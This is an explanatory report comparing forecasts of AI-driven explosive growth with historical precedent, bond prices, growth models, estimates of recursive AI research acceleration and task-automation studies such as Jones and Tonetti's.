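# How forecasts of rapid economic change from AI compare with historical precedent and market prices

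## Growth rates, past cases and market prices: what the dispute is about

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces from one year to the next. In the United States it has stayed near 2% a year for about 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Some of the people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to raise growth far above that rate within years or a few decades, by taking over work that only humans can do now. Most economists expect a much smaller effect. The highest forecasts are more than ten times the lowest, and people who cannot judge the technology need another way to check them.

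Forecasts of rapid growth from AI can be checked against history, to see how often anything has raised growth by as much, and against the behaviour of people with money at stake. Someone who lends to the US government for thirty years, buys shares in a chip maker or pays for a data centre is acting on some belief about the future economy, and the price or the amount spent is a clue to that belief. Neither check is conclusive. A forecast that fits neither the record nor the prices may be wrong, but the past cases may also be poor comparisons, investors may not have thought the question through, or the theory that connects growth to prices may be faulty.

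### The rates in dispute

The usual measure of output is real gross domestic product (GDP), which The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) describes as the inflation-adjusted value of everything a country produces. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDPs.

The benchmark at the high end comes from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked how likely world output is to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he called "explosive growth". That threshold is about ten times the growth rate since 1900, which was about 3% a year according to his summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

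Others have since suggested similar growth rates for nearer dates. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a trade brief, lists several examples. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness", wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond".

The forecasts governments use for their budgets are at the other end. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical baseline for US growth as 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The experts surveyed for the paper forecast growth of up to about 4% a year if AI progresses rapidly and machines come to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

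| Growth per year | Time to double | Size of the economy after 25 years | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times today's | Government and private forecasters, in their usual medium-run baseline |
| 4% | 18 years | 2.7 times | Experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues, if AI progress is rapid |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 times | Dario Amodei, at the top of his range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 times | Leopold Aschenbrenner, as something that could happen |

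The rows measure slightly different things. The first two cover the United States, while Davidson's threshold is for the whole world. Davidson's claim that growth has been steady for the last 150 years refers to output per person in the leading economies, which leaves out growth due to rising population. These differences would matter if the dispute were over one percentage point of growth, but they hardly affect a dispute between 2% and 30%.

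The third column shows why the dispute matters, since small differences in growth rates become large if they last. Growth compounds, so an economy growing at an annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its present size after *t* years. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate when the rate is low. Over fifty years, 2% growth multiplies output by 2.7 and 4% growth by 7.1. The experts' 4% looks modest beside the rows below it, but as a lasting rate for the United States it would be about double the country's growth rate since the 1870s.

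The same formula can be applied to predictions that don't state a growth rate. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would require only about 15% a year. Testing the prediction requires first deciding which of these it means.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared published scenarios and traced the gap between high and low estimates largely to a single assumption. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, while economists, with a few notable exceptions, do not. The low estimates also cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

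In the survey by Karger and colleagues, by contrast, experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of when they expected it to arrive. The survey is probably the better guide to the central dispute, because it separates these two beliefs, while a comparison of published scenarios combines them. Someone can accept nearly everything AI researchers claim about the technology and still expect 4% growth, for instance because, as Jones argues, a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back all the rest.

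### Output and productivity so far

An economy can produce more if people work more hours or produce more in each hour. Output per hour is called labour productivity. People can work only so many hours, so a lasting rise in living standards has mostly had to come from higher productivity.

Labour productivity can rise because workers get more machines, or because firms find better ways of using the workers and machines they already have. Economists track the second with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. The distinction matters for AI because a boom in building data centres can raise output for a while even if nobody has yet become better at turning inputs into output.

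US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the most recent official estimate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (25 November 2026). Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter, and the annual rate shows how much it would grow if that pace lasted a full year.

Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence, because quarterly rates vary widely. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the last. A Russian financial news item, MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), gives growth of 2.1% for 2025 as a whole and a September projection by the Federal Reserve of 2.3% for 2026. The latest figure may also change again, as a third estimate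 is due on 23 December. The agency's first estimate was 3.4%, and The Rio Times attributes the revision largely to revised data on software prices.

Productivity also grew faster in the third quarter than over the full year. Third-quarter output in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government, rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours rose by 0.1%, so output per hour rose by 3.6%. These are preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). They predate the upward revision to GDP, so the bureau may well raise them. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

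That 2.1% is no acceleration from the bureau's revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, reported in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. The last very strong quarter did not lead to a boom either. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%, with a warning that quarterly figures often swing widely, and the gain over the next four quarters was that same 2.1%.

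Productivity has grown somewhat faster since the end of 2019, at 2.2% a year compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. At the recent rate, output per hour doubles in 32 years rather than 47. Haver Analytics dates the run of firm increases to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing is only weak evidence that AI caused the increases, and the pandemic had badly disrupted the productivity data just before.

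AI systems have meanwhile improved much faster. O'Neill and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2025 the difficulty of the tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months, more than tripling each year. They add that it is not yet known whether the trend holds for real-world work. On one framework for measuring general intelligence, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 57%.

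Both sides can accept this contrast. If the benefits come late, productivity growth would be slow today even if a take-off were coming, just as it would be if none were. The statistics for 2026 may look much the same whether growth is heading for 30% or 2%, so the argument turns to other kinds of evidence.

### Past cases as a yardstick

Suppose a builder promises a couple a new kitchen in six weeks. To judge whether he will finish on time, they could go through his plan step by step, or they could ask twenty neighbours who have had a kitchen put in. Suppose fourteen of the neighbours waited longer than their builder had promised. The twenty kitchens are a *reference class*, the set of past cases the couple treat as similar to their own. The *base rate* of delay in that class is fourteen in twenty, or 70%.

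The second method works largely because it does not use the details of the plan, which tend to leave out whatever goes wrong. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of class. If five of the twenty neighbours hired this same builder, and he finished on time for four of them, the base rate of delay for that class is 20%, but from a much smaller sample. The couple has no rule for choosing between this figure and the one for all twenty neighbours.

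Choosing a comparison is even harder for AI. Growth in the leading economies has hardly changed over the last 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years, as Davidson stresses. Whether a further acceleration would seem unusual therefore depends on which of these records is used. A third option is to compare AI with earlier *general purpose technologies*, which spread through most industries and prompt further inventions, such as steam, electricity and computing.

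When an event has never occurred in the chosen class, its base rate is zero, but its probability can still be above zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates that probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that no successes in *n* trials gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). If each of the last 150 years of American growth is a trial, the chance of 30% growth next year is 1 in 152. If the trials are steam, electricity and computing, the chance that the next such technology brings 30% growth is 1 in 5. Neither figure is reliable enough to bet on. The first is a chance per year and the second a chance per technology, and the rule doesn't determine which unit to use.

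### What a bond price says about distant years

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. In the simplest kind, the borrower promises a single payment, say $100 in ten years. If investors buy that promise for $67.56 today, their money grows by 4% a year until the payment arrives, and this 4% is the bond's *yield*. If the price drops to $61.39, a new buyer gets a yield of 5%. Price and yield move in opposite directions because the payment is fixed.

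Part of an ordinary bond's yield only makes up for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a lender who earns 4% can buy only about 1.5% more each year. This return after inflation is the *real interest rate*, and it is the right one to compare with growth forecasts, which are also net of inflation. Nobody knows an ordinary bond's real rate in advance. But the US Treasury also sells TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. If prices rise by 30% over the life of the bond, a $100 repayment becomes $130. Buyers of TIPS therefore lock in purchasing power, and the yield is a real interest rate that anyone can look up.

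Economists commonly expect real interest rates to be high when growth is high, because people who think they will be much richer later have less reason to save now, and firms with profitable things to build want to borrow more. If investors expect real rates of 1% for the next thirty years, they will pay about $74 now for an inflation-protected $100 at the end of that period. If they come to believe that AI will transform the economy after ten years and that real rates will be 10% a year for the remaining twenty, the same payment is worth 100/(1.01^10 × 1.10^20), or about $13. Anyone who paid more would expect to earn less than they could by making short loans and renewing them at the higher rates.

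The price drops from $74 to $13 as soon as buyers change their minds, though the growth is still ten years away. The price of a long bond therefore reflects investors' beliefs about years for which there are no statistics yet. The price of a ten-year bond would not change in this example, so comparing bonds of different lengths gives some idea of when investors expect a change. An investor who foresaw the transformation before everybody else could bet against long bonds and profit as others came to agree, without waiting for the growth.

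Long-term bond yields are never a perfect measure of expected growth. Investors usually want some extra yield for tying up their money for so long, called the *term premium*, and this can change for reasons unrelated to growth. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth may raise future profits, but higher interest rates make a given future profit worth less today. TIPS payments are fixed in real terms, so only the change in interest rates affects their present value.

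### Scoring a forecast of something that has never happened

People usually judge forecasters by their track records. A weather service is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days it gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single wet day cannot show that 70% was the right number. It could also have rained if the true chance had been 40% or 95%.

Two forecasters in 2026 might put the chance of explosive growth by 2050 at 1% and 30%. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If explosive growth does not happen, the first forecaster scores 0.0001 and the second 0.09. If it does, they score 0.98 and 0.49. Either result would be weak evidence of whose probability was more reasonable given what was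 known in 2026. A hundred independent questions of the same kind would make it easy to tell, because about one event would happen if the first forecaster were right and about thirty if the second were. But there is only one world economy, so this forecast can be tested only once, and its deadline is 2050.

An alternative is to trust people who have forecast other questions well, and Karger and colleagues included a group of highly accurate forecasters in their survey. Such people earn their records mostly on events that resolve within months or a few years, often with good base rates available. Nobody has been able to measure whether that skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

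Bond prices partly avoid the difficulty because investors gain or lose money as opinion shifts, long before 2050. But these investors have never seen explosive growth either, and they have had no more practice than anyone else at judging how likely it is.

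## The case for explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth is that AI could remove the limit that labour places on growth. In standard growth theory, growth stays slow because a country can add machines by saving more, but can't add workers that way. If AI systems could do all the work that people do, firms could buy extra labour as they now buy machines. They could also use AI systems as extra researchers, who might then improve the AI systems themselves.

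### Workers that firms can buy

Economists often describe an economy's output *Y* with the equation

*Y* = *A* · *K*^α · *L*^(1−α)

where *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. The exponent α measures how much output depends on capital, and a common value is one third. At that value, doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

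According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an economy in which only capital feeds back into output can grow steadily but not explosively. Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output each year, and 5% of its capital wears out annually. Its capital stops growing once it is worth five years of output, because all new investment then goes on replacements. After that, only more workers or better methods can raise output.

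Now suppose that AI systems can do any job, and that firms can get more of them by spending money on chips and power. Investment then adds to labour as well as capital. If both double, output doubles, and so does the amount available to invest, so returns no longer diminish. The combined stock of machines and AI workers grows at the rate

*g* = *s* · *q* − δ

where *s* is the share of output invested, *q* is the yearly output from each dollar of the stock, and δ is the share that wears out. Keep *s* at 25% and δ at 5%. If each dollar of the stock produces 50 cents a year, the economy grows by 7.5% a year, and if it produces $1.40, by 30%. An AI worker that costs $50,000 and does work worth $70,000 a year would meet the higher figure, as long as buildings and ordinary machines multiplied fast enough to keep it busy.

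Growth in this example is fast but steady. If methods also improve, *q* rises and the growth rate climbs every year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the models of this scenario and say the large effect of fully automated production, with machines that can replicate themselves, is robust.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argued that for most of history, extra output supported more people, who supplied more labour and more ideas. The link between output and labour broke when richer families began to have fewer children, but he argued that AI workers would restore it. He concluded that economic theory gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

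Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in their review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They expected an AI workforce to boost output because it grows with investment and can expand very quickly, and they expected a further jump if most of the automation happened within a short period. After considering nine counterarguments, they judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

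### Research that feeds on itself

So far *A* has been a given number, but research makes it grow. A common equation for this is

growth of *A* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that this has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research.

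In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The equation shows that an explosion does not follow automatically, because research problems may get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them.

The balance is easiest to see when AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of chips is fixed. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of the software. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles too. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

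growth of *A* = θ · *A*^(λ−β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ/β is above one, so progress accelerates, and lowers it if the ratio is below one. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a more intuitive version of the test, based on how many times research output doubles when cumulative input doubles. If output doubles exactly once, growth stays constant.

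Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If β is 0.5, the ratio of λ to β is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. If ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, β is 1, the ratio is 0.75, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if λ/β = 1.5 | Months needed if λ/β = 0.75 |
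|---|---|---|
| 1st (to 2 times the start) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd (to 4 times) | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| 5th (to 32 times) | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 10th (to 1,024 times) | 2.5 | 57.1 |
| All ten together | 62 (5.2 years) | 295 (24.6 years) |

The slower case still produces a lot of progress, though at a falling rate. In the faster case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 6.3 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. No real technology can reach it, so the equation must stop applying before then.

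The equation may stop applying quite early. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws attention to the time each loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Growth can approach a singularity only if this time rapidly shrinks towards zero. In the example, the twentieth doubling would have to take about two weeks. If developers still needed a month to train and test a new system, growth could not keep following the equation, though it could be faster than exponential for a while.

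### The measured returns to software research

Researchers cannot observe λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from past progress. When software efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied this method to recent AI systems. His central estimates are that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, both expressed as continuous rates, is 1.07. He compared this with earlier estimates for several kinds of software.

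| Software studied | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Recent AI systems, Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The evidence on diminishing returns does not settle the debate. Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below one.

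An objection that is harder to answer is that AI research depends on chips as well as researchers, because testing ideas involves training many trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. The supply of chips has also grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than staff. If experiments account for half of research input, Tadepalli's ratio drops from 1.07 to about 0.9, because some of the progress credited to researchers came from extra chips.

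The fixed number of chips would also weaken the loop itself. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI researchers and on experiments, and the computing available for experiments stays the same. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41%, and λ/β would have to exceed two for progress to accelerate. Better software might overcome this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs, but not if experiments have to grow with the largest models to remain useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one study of how well researchers and experiments can replace each other, and its results were inconclusive.

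Tadepalli points out another problem with counting researchers. The simple equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore also requires that AI become more efficient at the tasks it can do, and that the share of tasks only humans can do shrink fast enough.

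The required speed depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. When it is below one, each task is hard to do without. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from GATE, a 2025 model by the research group Epoch AI that simulates AI development, automation and economic growth together. If σ is this elasticity and a 1% rise in *A* shrinks the human-only share by μ%, the added condition is that λμ/((1−σ)β) exceeds one. Progress can accelerate without limit in this model even though people always have some tasks left.

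Tadepalli puts this second ratio at 3.45, well above the threshold. This figure relies on his estimate of how much research AI can do, based on the length of the test tasks it completes. By his calculation, each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. This is a bold extrapolation from 96 test tasks. Real research projects may be hard for reasons other than their length, in which case the share that needs humans would shrink more slowly.

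When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for almost half the uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

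### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

AI systems already help build their successors, a process often called recursive self-improvement. The term covers anything from minor help to full automation, so Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their September 2026 paper, they estimated that it would not yet, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

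One analysis measured AI systems by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough estimate of the actual gain, based on the productivity engineers report, is about 9%.

The 15% comes from two assumptions. One is that λ/β is about 1, since software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The other is that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For each round of improvement to be as strong as the last, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. At 9% per point, they would raise it by only about 75%, and each round would be weaker than the last.

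This result is sensitive to the value of λ/β. If λ/β were 1.89, the central estimate for language models, the threshold would drop to about 8% and the loop would already sustain itself. If it were 0.83, as in computer chess, the threshold would be nearly 19%. Two of the paper's authors stressed the uncertainty in a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

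The evidence on the 9% is also weak. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview puts the productivity gain at about four times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. On research benchmarks, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

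Companies also report that AI is taking over longer pieces of work. Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes another paper from September 2026. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Anthropic has sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, but Tadepalli notes that it publishes only the totals.

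OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that AI is doing far more of the work, but it also means that research input is growing faster than the calculation assumes. Unless software progress has sped up to match, the return to research must have fallen below Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

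The greater concern in the paper summarised by GovAI is a later "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress would take months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. The paper argues that preliminary evidence suggests this could overcome both diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

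InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists among the authors the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. They accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Their claim is therefore compatible with the 9% estimate, which describes AI systems that still do only part of the research.

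An acceleration could also start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses chips at 50% of their full efficiency. AI might improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. Progress would speed up while such gains lasted, then slow down once AI could not make the remaining improvements.

### From better software to a larger economy

Even unlimited progress in AI software would not by itself make the economy grow by 30% a year. AI might become excellent at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

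Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled how an acceleration could spread. Research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, rather than if it reaches 30% a year. In their model, the rate keeps rising when these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

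Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together. Suppose that a 1% rise in software knowledge increases the yearly additions to it by 0.8%, and that the same is true of hardware. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because yearly additions would grow by a smaller percentage than the stock of knowledge. Suppose also that a 1% rise in either increases additions to the other by 0.3%. When both rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 1.1%, and progress in both speeds up. With many industries, the condition for acceleration is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these responses exceeds one.

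Davidson and colleagues built a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Tasks left to humans did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. Because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, its six-year result is not a forecast for the world of 2026, where Anthropic puts automation of its own research at 26%.

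Physical capital is a harder limit to overcome, since factories and power stations take years to build. The earlier example of 30% growth assumed that investment became productive immediately. If it takes two years instead, each year's new capacity comes from investment made two years earlier, when output was smaller, and the growth rate solves *g* = *s* · *q* · *e*^(−2*g*) − δ. With the same numbers, growth drops from 30% to about 19%. To return to 30%, the country would have to invest about 46% of its output instead of 25%.

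GATE allows for this kind of friction by making investment more expensive the faster firms invest. Energy may be even scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power and capital could slow the growth of computing, on which past software progress has depended. Such shortages would probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, unless some input could not be expanded at any price. But they make it seem unlikely that a sudden advance in software could noticeably raise world output within months.

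Governments could also deliberately slow the process. Erdil and Besiroglu counted regulation among the main open questions in 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it could delay deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. The September paper on an intelligence explosion calls for limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow and for the power to halt risky experiments. The growth equations contain no such limits, so they describe the growth that would be possible if governments let companies use the technology freely.

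## The case that tasks left to humans hold growth back

Economists who expect modest growth often accept that AI will eventually do most tasks better than people. But they argue that an economy also needs the remaining tasks, and that these limit how much it can produce. A *weak link* is a task that is hard to automate and essential to production.

### A chain in which every task counts

Suppose a building firm's carpenters can frame ten houses a month but its electricians can wire only six. The firm finishes six houses a month, and it would still finish six if a machine could frame any number of houses for free. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

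Most firms have more leeway than this. If framing cost nothing, the builder might switch to designs with more timber and less wiring. The elasticity of substitution is zero for the builder who always finishes six houses, and higher for one who can switch. At one half, output follows a simple rule:

1/*Y* = *s*₁/*y*₁ + *s*₂/*y*₂ + …

Here *Y* is total output relative to today's, each *y* is the amount done of one task relative to today's, and each *s* is that task's current share of total cost. If AI can do an unlimited amount of some tasks, their terms in the sum drop to zero. When those tasks together make up a share *s* of costs, the other terms add up to 1 − *s*, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*).

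Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Eliminating half of all costs would double output, and eliminating 90% would multiply it by ten. The first 50% would therefore add as much as today's output, the next 40% would add eight times today's output, and a further 9% would add ninety times.

Under the same rule, growth might speed up late. If AI eliminated another 2% of today's costs each year, output would grow by 2% in the first year, by 4% in the year after half of today's costs were gone, and by 25% in the year after 90% were gone.

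In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the formula for any elasticity σ below one. Output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of today's costs that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
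| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The 33% row roughly represents AI doing all cognitive work, assuming such work earns half of all pay and pay is two thirds of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total gain is 50%. If all of that arrived within a decade, it would add about four percentage points a year to growth, but only until the gain was complete. At an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain is less than 20%.

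Jones gives a similar figure in his essay on AI and the economic future. In one of his calculations, AI replaces half of all inputs and raises GDP by 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. That increase matches an elasticity of 0.2.

Much depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly for AI. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because they include the effect of firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli took from the GATE model, free cognitive work would raise output by 89%.

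Their other evidence is that computers' share of income in US private business dropped from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. The drop is good evidence that computing did not replace much else, but weaker evidence about systems that might do the other tasks too.

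The formula also leaves out the gains from displaced workers moving to other tasks, because it holds the workers and machines on those tasks fixed. If AI takes over the cognitive half of paid work and the displaced workers move to the other half, twice as many people do the tasks that still need them. At an elasticity of one half, output then doubles rather than rising by 50%.

Dario Amodei described such a shift in May 2026. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, quotes him as saying that after 90% of a job is automated, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on strategy and judgment. Moving between occupations is harder than moving between tasks within one, so the full doubling would take time. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their simulations of future growth, so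 the simulations are a better guide than the one-off formula.

### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti based those simulations on a study of past automation. The figures below are from version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of this came from machines getting better at their tasks, and how much from people getting better at theirs. They split the growth as follows:

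productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their own tasks with gains that favour neither people nor machines, such as better products.

To use this equation, they needed to know how fast tasks had been automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period and judge how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

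They also assumed that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Their reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks that are hard for people take many hours of work, so firms gain most by automating them.

When machines take over such tasks, this frees many workers for the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, the shift adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year, to overall labour productivity growth. Since that growth was only 2.3% a year, the baseline is at most about −0.1%, and machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

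Firms hand a task to a machine when the machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch brings no gain at first. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened if no further tasks had moved to machines after 1950. Machines would have become far better at a fixed set of tasks, but the tasks left to people would have held back growth, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared.

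These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation were half as high, machines' lead over people would be at least 0.1 points a year rather than 3.6. The task lists also included only work that existed in 1950. They leave out newer kinds of human work, so 81% probably overstates the share of today's work that machines do.

### The path to 2040 and beyond

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation produces more output, some of which pays for research, and research improves the machines, so growth speeds up, but very slowly at first. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, income per person is only about 3% above its old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060. Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075.

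Growth after that depends on the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth slowly climbs towards 19% a year. Income is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show whether an explosion was coming.

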